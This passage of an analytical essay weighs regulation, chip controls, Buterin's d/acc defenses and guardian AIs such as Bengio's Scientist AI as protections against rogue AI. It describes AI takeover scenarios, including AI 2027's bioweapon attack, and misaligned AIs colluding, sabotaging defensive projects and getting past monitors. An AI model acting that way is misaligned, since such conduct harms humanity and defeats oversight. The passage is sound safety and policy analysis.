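Binding rules can also fail to pass, or be weakened later. Utah's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor plans to bring it back. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with one that the privacy group EPIC says drops many important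 safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that governments can restrict AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year over the objections of a technology trade group, and in 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal government can also act quickly. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, Scribner writes, and Mythos returned only in a limited form with added safeguards. Officials used export controls, as Congress had passed no new AI law for that purpose.

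The bills to ban superintelligence remain a long way from becoming law. The American bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until the new department had written safety rules, and several employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November both the House and Senate versions were still in committee. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump, who has resisted greater oversight, could veto it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British bill, writes in *Superintelligent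 AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the MP Alex Sobel introduced that bill on September 8 and that more than 70 parliamentarians have asked the prime minister to adopt it.

All this is good evidence that voluntary promises are weak and that binding rules are hard to pass, but much poorer evidence that binding rules fail once passed, because few governments have tried them. Controls on AI chips provide better evidence on that question, because enforceable rules have existed there for some years.

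### Chips, data centers and treaties

Very few companies make the hardware behind frontier AI. In an article for Persuasion, Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines TSMC needs, and that Nvidia produces most of the leading designs. The data centers that train frontier models use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

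Ross seems to go too far in calling it all but impossible to regulate the manufacture and supply of chips even with one dominant supplier. It would be difficult to build a secret rival to TSMC, and Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. He proposes putting all sizable clusters in monitored data centers, sending new chips only there, and using monitoring equipment to detect forbidden training runs. People could keep using existing models that are not dangerous. To prepare, governments could require new chips to report their location and could stop chip-making equipment from spreading to more countries. Neither step would halt AI development.

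Recent experience with export controls is less encouraging. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, but the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. In November, it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist and moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers.

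Besides the smuggling, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. The government seems to have relaxed its controls by choice, not because it could not enforce them, but a rule that lobbying can undo still does not offer dependable protection.

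A small leak of chips could also be serious. Knowing where 99% of the world's chips are would not be enough if the remaining 1% could support a dangerous training run. One percent of 880,000 chips is 8,800, which is not far below Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model.

Supporters of a treaty point to the START nuclear arms agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. This is a useful precedent for getting inspectors into military facilities, but AI models are harder to track than missiles because they can be copied onto a drive. Miotti adds that no country has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. Several more countries acquired the bomb in that time, but governments could live with that because the new owners had reason not to use it. Governments might not be able to live with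 a rogue AI, so an AI treaty would need to prevent more violations than the nuclear treaties did.

Miotti himself warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become small enough to make monitoring impossible. Barnett agrees that the opportunity to act may be closing and says nobody knows how to recognize the point of no return. People who want a ban and people who think one is hopeless therefore largely agree that the resources needed are shrinking, but disagree about whether there is still time to act.

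### What follows if some projects escape

Suppose ten projects could each build a dangerous AI. Eight are fairly careful and have a 10% chance of losing control of it, while two are reckless and have a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one project loses control is

1 − 0.9⁸ × 0.7² ≈ 79%.

Suppose a law stops the eight careful projects but misses both reckless ones, which is roughly what critics of regulation expect. The probability still falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a rule can prevent a good deal of harm even if it fails to stop the worst offenders. The law would make things worse only if stopping the careful projects made the reckless ones more dangerous, perhaps by depriving everyone else of good defenses, as supporters of open AI fear.

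The same example makes a strong case for having defenses. A 51% risk is still terrible, and no one who supports a ban can promise that it will catch every project, so even someone who wants the strictest possible treaty has good reason to fund a backup. But the remaining 51% risk doesn't justify giving up the law, because without the law the backup would have to cope with all ten projects.

Some of the reasons for doubt also support stronger regulation. The weakness of the White House accord is a reason to make its promises binding. The danger of theft is a reason to require companies to guard their weights, and rivalry with China is a reason to seek an agreement that both countries can verify. Falling costs are the hardest of these problems to address with better law, because they could eventually make even a well-designed treaty ineffective.

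How good the backup defenses have to be depends on how the rules fail. If inspectors keep control of the big data centers but lose track of small ones, defenders will mostly face cheap models some years behind the best. If a major government secretly breaks a treaty, they could face a frontier AI with an army protecting its power supply.

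## Hardening the world with many separate defenses

People who expect some dangerous project to slip past the rules can prepare by making the world harder to attack, even without knowing which project it will be. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, has been a leading advocate of this approach, which he calls d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

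### What d/acc proposes

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that society should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and discourage those that mainly help attackers. He was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted faster technological progress in general. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but doubted that the pursuit of profit alone would produce the right technologies.

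His proposal covers four fields. Resilient infrastructure would let people live without long international supply chains, whose collapse would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defense would keep diseases from spreading. Computer security deals with acts that everyone recognizes as attacks, such as breaking into a bank account. His term "info-defense" refers to defense against scams, rumors and other cases in which people may disagree about who is doing wrong.

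Most of these defenses work without identifying or outwitting a rogue AI. An air filter removes a virus whether a terrorist, a government or an AI made it, and the filter cannot turn against its owner as a guardian AI might. d/acc therefore depends less on alignment than most other forms of defensive AI do, at least until the defenders need advanced AI to design and install the equipment.

Buterin also favors defense for a political reason. He thinks Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a decentralized government by making it hard to invade. Good defensive technology could do something similar for everyone. For example, if people could make vaccines faster, governments would have less reason to go after those who spread a disease.

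His confidence comes partly from history. One generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, as happened with London's smog. But he stresses that these fixes took deliberate effort. One of his best examples, the recovery of the ozone layer, depended on an international treaty, so it supports regulation at least as much as defensive technology. People also had decades to repair the ozone layer, which they would not have in a sudden attack.

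In 2023 Buterin did not claim that these defenses would be enough against superhuman AI. He considered keeping many AIs in balance so that none could dominate, but he thought the balance would probably be unstable. His experience with Ethereum made him doubtful, because the share of the most popular program for running it fell from over 70% to below 45% only after people worked to reduce it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead quickly, and once AIs were more powerful than humans, nothing could restore the balance. He preferred to connect human minds ever more closely to computers, starting with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps ending with uploaded minds. This is far more speculative than air filters and would take much longer.

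### The scenario he disputes

By 2025 he was more willing to defend d/acc as a protection against superhuman AI. That April, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the worse of its two endings, OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030, when humans get in its way, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They silently infect almost everyone before the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

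In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the attacker in that scenario gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. The scenario's timeline includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and people with that much biological knowledge should be much better at protecting themselves from a virus. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

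This is a good reason not to compare a 2030 attacker with 2025 defenses. But his argument works only if someone other than Consensus-1 controls the second-strongest AI, and his critics focused on that assumption.

### Keeping a disease from spreading

Buterin's biological defenses begin with indoor air. Filters trap the tiny droplets that carry viruses, and ventilation replaces stale air with air from outside. Far-ultraviolet lamps damage viruses floating in a room. Their light has a shorter wavelength than that of older germicidal lamps, and the outer layer of dead skin absorbs most of it, so people may be able to leave them on in occupied rooms. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air settles at about

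virus per cubic meter = (virus breathed out per hour) ÷ (cubic meters cleaned per hour).

Cleaning a room's air four times as fast therefore cuts people's exposure to a virus by three quarters. The benefit is smaller for two people talking face to face, who breathe each other's air before any filter can clean it.

Early genetic sequencing would help people notice an outbreak. A PCR test, the standard laboratory test for Covid, looks for a known stretch of genetic code, so it cannot find an unknown virus. Sequencing can read new code in samples from the environment. Combined with sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, it would make it much harder for an epidemic to spread unnoticed. Someone would still have to recognize that an unfamiliar sequence was dangerous, which could be difficult if an AI had designed it to look harmless.

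Immune protection would help people who breathe in the virus anyway. In 2023 Buterin imagined a system that could detect an outbreak and get a targeted vaccine or other protective treatment to people around the world within a month, perhaps as a nasal spray they could make locally and give themselves. Balvi, a fund he set up, pays for vaccine projects, far-ultraviolet research and air filters. In a January 2025 essay, he noted progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in indoor air (Buterin 2025, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, Chinese translation).

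Epidemiologists measure how fast a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission 4-fold, immediate warnings 3-fold and a stronger immune response in the airways 1.5-fold. If these effects are independent, they multiply:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

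Suppose a disease is about as contagious as measles, so that each case infects 15 others when nobody is immune. All three measures together cut that number by a factor of 18, to about 0.83, and the disease dies out.

| Combined cut in transmission | R, starting from 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.75 | Spreads fast |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | Spreads |
| 15-fold | 1.0 | Holds steady |
| 18-fold | 0.83 | Dies out |
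| 20-fold | 0.75 | Dies out |

Buterin puts the overall range at "perhaps 10-20x" and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. The table shows that the lower half of his range would not be enough for a disease this contagious. When R is 0.83, 1,000 initial infections lead to about 6,000 in all, but when R is 3.75, a single infection leads to about 550,000 new ones in the tenth round of spread, if enough people are still susceptible.

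The three factors are rough guesses. No country has installed all these measures together, so nobody has measured their combined effect. Trials in single buildings could not measure it either, because a child who breathes clean air at school can still catch the disease at home. Suppose clean air reaches only the places where 60% of transmission happens. Transmission then falls to 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4 = 55% of what it was, which is a 1.8-fold cut instead of a 4-fold one. Even if the other two measures work perfectly, R is about 1.8 and the disease keeps spreading.

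The 3-fold cut from warnings may also be delayed, because a test usually has to be designed for a specific pathogen. Until someone identifies the new pathogen, only the air and immune measures may work. Together they cut transmission 6-fold, leaving R at 2.5. At that rate, 100 infections lead to nearly 10,000 new ones in the fifth round of spread. So the defense depends heavily on how quickly sequencing finds the pathogen, unless the personal sensors can detect an infection without identifying its cause.

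### Where biology favors the attacker

Buterin's 2023 essay itself contains much of the evidence that biology favors attack. Crowded cities and air travel help diseases spread, and better tools are making it easier to create deadly viruses. A person could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the material within five days. Unlike a nuclear attack, an artificial plague may leave no sign of who was responsible, so the threat of retaliation deters it less.

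The attacker also has an advantage in timing, because defenders have to equip most of a country's buildings before the attack comes. The attacker needs only one pathogen that works, and if it can see the defenses, it can look for one that gets around them. An 18-fold cut would not stop a disease with a starting R of 25, and clean air would do little against one that spread through water or insects.

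Buterin admits that his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognize. Buterin thinks neither threat could produce the sudden, clean victory in AI 2027. He may be right, but that would not rule out a slower defeat.

None of this gives a reliable ratio of attackers' costs to defenders' costs. It does suggest that attackers have the advantage today, and that permanent defenses such as filters would reduce it, because they work against many pathogens nobody has designed yet.

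These defenses could also be worth having even if they failed to stop an attack. Buterin expects an all-out biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do. He aims instead to give any attack a high chance of at least partly failing, so that an AI that was already powerful might decide against trying. Suppose Consensus-1 could infect ten million people directly, but R was only 0.83. About 60 million people would catch the disease, which would be a catastrophe but would leave most of humanity alive and aware of the danger.

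Deterrence of this kind works best on an AI with a lot to lose. It would be less effective against a "blitz" by an AI that expects to be deleted anyway. An AI that could wait safely might also delay its attack until it found a way around the defenses.

### Software that attackers cannot break into

Buterin expects defenders to win at computer security in the long run, because developers will be able to run the best bug-finding AI on a program before they release it. He also has some hope for formal proof, which uses mathematics to show that code does what it should. Many security professionals are less optimistic, and think that nobody can make computers truly secure and the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly. Buterin accepts that a superintelligent bug finder would discover many flaws if only the attacker had it, so his argument depends on defenders getting similar tools early.

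His evidence includes a falling trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code. The trend comes from a survey produced by an AI research tool, and it assumes that programmers use the best security techniques, so it is weak evidence about ordinary software. An attacker may also need only one of the remaining flaws. His 2023 essay has a better example. For over a decade, anyone able to hack into users' cryptocurrency wallets could have stolen enormous sums anonymously, and although thieves stole a lot, most of the money remained safe. This shows that well-built defenses can hold against highly motivated people, but it is much less certain that they would hold against a superhuman AI.

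Buterin expects some software flaws to persist because people find it hard to specify what they want a program to do. He expects others to remain in unimportant software because companies tend to spend their savings on new features instead of better security. He thinks neither problem applies to the small amount of code that keeps people alive, such as the software controlling a city's air filters. Defenders could isolate that code and check it far more thoroughly. They would also need computer chips they could inspect, because perfect software is no protection if an attacker has tampered with the hardware.

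Buterin's boldest argument starts from AI 2027's own scenario, in which 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI each think 2,400 times faster than a human. If they could not write secure code, he says, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence really is. This argument shows that secure software may be possible, but not that the AI in the scenario would provide it. A misaligned AI could be able to write secure code and still choose to leave a flaw in it.

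### AI assistants that resist persuasion

A population with excellent filters and secure computers could still lose if an AI talked people out of using them. Consensus-1 might persuade voters that the defenses were unnecessary, or that anyone building them was a criminal. Buterin thinks a more fragmented internet would help, since no single platform could then reach everyone. He also wants each person to have an AI assistant that runs on their own device and is loyal to them.

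Simple versions exist. Taiwan's Message Checker app scans messages on the user's phone, and Buterin's examples of such checks cover web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. If a voter received a moving speech against air filters, the much more capable assistant he imagines might point out that a key statistic was false or that the speaker was targeting her particular fears. She would then have the help of an analyst only slightly less capable than the superhuman persuader.

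It may well be easier to point out a misleading argument than to invent one, in which case an assistant somewhat weaker than the persuader could be good enough. But the persuader could make a case that is true in every detail and still leaves out what matters most. The user also has to trust her assistant, and a skilled persuader would try to undermine that trust.

Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very hard on the scenario's timeline. He suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. This would be far more practical than equipping billions of people, but the attacker would also have fewer people to fool.

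### Three conditions for success

Buterin says that protecting more than a small group of enthusiasts depends on three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack and disable every country's or city's defenses.
- Consensus-1 does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

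He thinks the condition about local control may or may not be met. Governments might all hand their security to one large contractor, or they could choose technology that local groups build and anyone can inspect. His arguments about software and persuasion are meant to show that people could meet the other two conditions.

Defenses that look separate can also fail together if they share components. Much of the world's software relies on the same few encryption methods. In December 2026 the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that the US government and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid switch to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. If an attacker broke a widely used method before everyone had switched, cities with independent police forces could lose their defenses on the same day. Local control would help much more if the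 cities also used different systems.

### Surviving is not winning

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that countermeasures could foil any particular attack if a rival company had an aligned superintelligence to prepare them. He also thought that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean strike in the scenario he had helped to write, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology.

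But he thought Buterin's conditions would be enough only to prevent an immediate total defeat. If France had secure networks and a power grid that no AI could hack, it would survive the first strike but still face an enormous army of robots and drones that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China. Filters and secure software could not defeat that army. This reply is strong if the AI already controls the two largest economies, but it matters less if good defenses discourage the AI from attacking before it has built that army.

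Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone would have a trustworthy second-best AI. He thought a world could cure aging and still lose, because he imagined OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors in 2028. The AIs that invented the cures would then also be planning the attack. DeepCent's AI might be nearly as capable as OpenBrain's, but it would be misaligned too, because DeepCent had raced just as hard. American leaders would also be right not to trust a Chinese company's AI to check their own AI's claims.

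He feared that a defender six months behind would lose, and he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But he expected that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought a six-month lag would be acceptable because building new physical infrastructure takes years. Even if a superhuman AI designed a robot army in a week, it would still need factories to build it. Davidson's point seems right for armies but much weaker for hacking, where an attacker may need no new factories.

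Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that the AIs could fail to produce the most important defenses, or produce bad ones. Davidson thought humans might notice, since OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could retrain the AI. He conceded that a company in a race probably would not do this.

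Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. He thought some employees would become suspicious but would struggle to convince the rest, because there is usually an innocent reason to skip any particular project. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, answered that it would make a substantial difference if everyone at OpenBrain supported the defensive work and checked it as Davidson proposed. Kokotajlo said this was fair, and that he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees did not.

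### Whether separate AIs would work together

Buterin's plan needs several centers of power, which might mean AIs from different companies guarding different places. Finnveden's main objection, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, was that these AIs might all be misaligned. They would then have a reason to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains, so having different companies supply different parts of the armed forces might not help.

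Davidson asked why the AIs would side with each other instead of with some group of humans. One faction of AIs could expose the rest in return for a reward. Another commenter gave the example of three misaligned AIs that might each expect a third of the world's future resources if they cooperate. Humans could offer one of them 80% for help defeating the other two.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose five AIs are plotting, and each has a 20% chance of exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

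1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

But if they all reason the same way, the chance is only about 20%, no matter how many there are. Demski noted that companies train their AIs with similar methods and data, so hundreds of developers might provide less variety than one would expect.

Finnveden agreed that collusion was not certain and favored trying to offer AIs deals, but he doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. The AIs would probably find ways to communicate, and once they were capable enough, humans could no longer judge which of them was telling the truth. For example, an AI might accuse an honest rival and cite technical evidence that nobody could follow. He also thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a generous enough offer, even if it would save them.

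Davidson replied that humans have some advantages in making deals. They can use courts and contracts, while an AI planning a coup is already breaking the law and lying, which gives other AIs less reason to believe its promises. An AI with modest wants might also accept a small share of future resources, which a few people could offer without everyone else's agreement. And some evidence of a plot, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers, would be simple enough for anyone to understand. But he accepted that superhuman AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, whereas humans might not.

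The commenter Thane Ruthenis rejected such a deal. He argued that humans could not enforce it, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. If they asked it for tools to check that it was keeping its word, it would supply tools that did not work. His argument is persuasive for a lasting agreement with an AI far beyond human ability. It is less persuasive for a deal in which one AI exposes the others' plot, because humans could benefit immediately from an early enough warning without trusting that AI's later promises.

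Finnveden's objection also applies to other plans that rely on many AIs. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that broad access gives defenders better tools and that developers should use one another's AIs to check their own. Such checks would work well if the AIs had different faults and reported them honestly. Naam says he would reconsider his preference for many AIs if he believed that a single AI model could pose a serious risk of extinction. His view therefore depends partly on how powerful he thinks AI will be, which Buterin and his critics also disagree about.

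### Whether anyone would build the defenses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also commented on Kokotajlo's post. He said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, so he conceded nothing to it and did not address its details. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with AI. He asked anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI to talk these people out of their delusions, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments had neither shut down risky research on viruses nor invested heavily in fast defenses.

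His examples are good evidence that people often fail to prepare for harms they could have foreseen, but they don't show much about whether the defenses would work if someone built them. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but he expects advanced AI to speed up the work. Even if AI could install filters faster, a government would still have to order them, and people who doubt that an attack is coming have little reason to pay for them.

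Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing who would build the defenses, when, and how Consensus-1 would fail to stop them. Kokotajlo predicted that a persuasion-resistant assistant, for example, might not be technically possible until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI could already be working against whoever was building it. His request is reasonable because each defense can look feasible separately even if no one is ever both able and free to put them all in place.

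The two men also disagreed about how well people can protect themselves without going after attackers. Buterin wants more effort to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over any central system for finding threats. Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is practical, but he pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. Buterin had made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that nobody wants a world in which everyone must wear literal body armor. Kokotajlo thinks the best strategy for superhuman AI is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned.

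### Slowing AI as well

Buterin supports slowing AI development as well as building these defenses. He thinks superintelligent AI would be less dangerous if it arrived in 10 years instead of 3, and less dangerous still in 30, because people would have longer to prepare. He supports rules that make AI companies more transparent, and he welcomed the defeat of the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. He would prefer to slow dangerous AI through a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware. Such a treaty could use some of the same technology as secure chips. He regards military-adjacent groups as the main source of risk and insists that the treaty not exempt them.

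According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he had earlier proposed making those who use, deploy and develop AI legally liable, and a global "soft pause" that would cut available computing power by 90 to 99%. Better training methods would gradually cancel out such a cut. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a 90% cut delays developers by about two years and a 99% cut by about four. If it falls sixfold, the delays are about 15 months and two and a half years. A country could install many air filters in that time, but probably couldn't secure all its software without help from AI.

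Buterin's support for delay goes back to his first d/acc essay. In 2023 he ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and his respondents were hardly typical of the public, but the results made him wonder whether a ban on extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licensing a few companies to build it.

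Kokotajlo also wants international regulation of AI development, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defense. He shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI and trusting it to be aligned. The two disagree sharply about whether d/acc could stop Consensus-1, but they agree that governments should try to prevent a situation where it would need to.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin applies his argument to safety-minded companies. Scott Alexander had defended a backup plan in case the world fails to agree on a pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would race ahead of the others, stop just before their AI became truly dangerous, and spend their lead making it safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander would still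 prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen.

Buterin objects that everyone in the race can believe they are the good side, so the plan gives every company and country a reason to speed up. He prefers several safeguards that do not depend on one company's lead, including distributed defenses and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Alexander's plan tries to solve Kokotajlo's problem of the misaligned second-best AI by making the strongest AI trustworthy. However, if the company gets alignment wrong, its lead gives everyone else less chance of stopping its AI.

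## A guardian AI and whether it could be trusted

Air filters and secure software could weaken a rogue AI's attack, but they would leave the AI running. A guardian AI would find and stop the rogue AI. The proposals differ mostly in how much power the guardian would have, and people would need to trust a more powerful guardian more.

### Guardians that police the world

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described one of the most powerful versions of a guardian AI. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, and connect to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its programmers would tell it to prevent any technology that threatened its work, to help end disease and scarcity, and to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would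 oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would also have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, by which time people might know how to build a superintelligence safely. A year later, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

Nobody would give the Nanny daily orders. Goertzel wanted it to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its goals, but the goals would be very hard to change. He accepted that installing it would take either much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group acting without everyone else's permission. He answered only "Oops" when an imagined critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch.

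His reasons resemble the ones people give for doubting regulation. He thought nobody could halt technology, that mass destruction was getting cheaper, and that humans would be less and less able to keep watch. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably produce a good future. Most disagreement about his proposal concerns that last claim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a guardian AI that might need to act only once, performing a "pivotal act" that prevents others from building dangerous AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, uses the term more broadly for any act that greatly raises the chance of a good long-term future. Curing cancer would be wonderful but would not qualify, because it would leave the chances of good and bad superintelligences unchanged. Preventing all hostile superintelligences would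 qualify. So might using an AI to copy fifty human researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster, because each would then get about 27 years of thinking time per day to work on alignment.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's usual example of what a guardian AI could do is burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. The first developers of AGI would command the system, and they would have to align it on their first serious attempt, since a failure could kill everyone. He would accept an AI that could do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks developers using today's methods will not meet even that standard, and he spends most of the essay explaining why he expects them to fail.

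Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has suggested a coalition of AIs instead. In his "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state, many AIs would band together, with human help, against any AI that tried to dominate the rest. He takes the idea from anthropologists' accounts of human groups that unite to restrain a would-be tyrant. No single person or AI would be in charge. Humans would have to stay in the coalition, because he fears that fully independent AIs might cooperate against them.

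The Leviathan works only if no AI is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose a rogue AI controls 40% of the available computing power and nine others share the remaining 60% equally. The nine have the advantage if they all cooperate, but if three stay out, the other six have 40% and can only match the rogue. The group would also need a way to disable an AI that had made itself hard to destroy, and its members would have to avoid colluding, a problem Finnveden and Davidson debated in response to Buterin. Hendrycks admits that humans have little to offer advanced AIs in return for their loyalty. He claims only that a varied group is plausibly less risky than one dominant AI.

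### A guard that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, does without most of this power. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe an AI that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One of its uses would be to check the actions of an *agent*, which is an AI that plans and acts to achieve goals. The check would work roughly like this:

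1. The Scientist AI learns several theories that could explain its data and gives each one a probability.
2. An agent proposes an action, such as sending a file to an outside server.
3. The Scientist AI uses its theories to estimate the probability that the action will cause harm.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold that people have chosen, a filter called a guardrail blocks the action. Otherwise the agent goes ahead.

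Keeping several theories matters because one confident theory could miss the danger. Suppose the theory that the file is harmless has a probability of 90% and puts the chance of harm at 1 in 100,000. A rival theory, with a probability of 10%, says the file may contain stolen passwords and puts the chance at 1 in 100. The combined estimate is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the guardrail blocks the file, whereas a system that used only its favorite theory would have let it through.

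Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares an AI monitor to a prison guard, who must be honest even if the prisoner lies. He thinks today's monitors are so weak that powerful agents will eventually get past them, while a monitor built from the most capable agents might itself deceive people. A predictor could avoid both problems, because predicting harm requires understanding the world well but not wanting to change it.

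Much of the research plan aims to keep the Scientist AI free of goals. Language models learn what people would write, including lies, whereas the Scientist AI would record that someone wrote a statement and separately estimate whether it was true. It would learn from a fixed set of data, receive no reward for events in the outside world, and keep no memory between questions. A user could also ask it what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which would prevent self-fulfilling predictions.

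The Scientist AI would also start out favoring simpler theories. A theory that needs 10 extra bits of information to describe a hidden agenda would start out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely than the same theory without one. This helps, but goals could still emerge. Bengio and colleagues warn that some of the old dangers could return if people ask the system for plans of action, and say the problem needs more research.

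### How small risks add up

A threshold that sounds strict can still let through a great deal of harm. If an agent takes a million actions, and the guardrail allows each one at a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harmful actions is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

This is a worst case, because most actions would carry a risk well below the threshold. But if a single harmful action could be catastrophic, people would need to set the threshold at 1 in 100 million to get the expected number of harmful actions down to 0.01. Few predictors could tell a risk that small from one ten times larger, and a guardrail that strict might block much of the agent's useful work. The agent could also search for actions whose danger the predictor underestimates.

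*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore sets two limits, one for each answer the system releases and another for the added risk from the whole deployment. Both measure risk by the increase in the log-odds of harm, compared with a system that always declines to answer. If harm has probability p, its log-odds are

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

Suppose a thousand releases each add 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the increases accumulate. Together they add 10, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises a one-in-a-million probability to about 2%. The paper's theorems bound the chance that training produces a predictor whose guarded use exceeds the overall limit, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

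The comparison with declining to answer fits a guardian poorly, because doing nothing can also be dangerous. Suppose a defensive agent wants to disconnect a hospital's network before a rogue AI spreads from it. Blocking the agent might cause more deaths than letting it act. The same paper notes that such cases need a separate analysis and a cautious default action, but it is not obvious which action would be cautious in the hospital's case.

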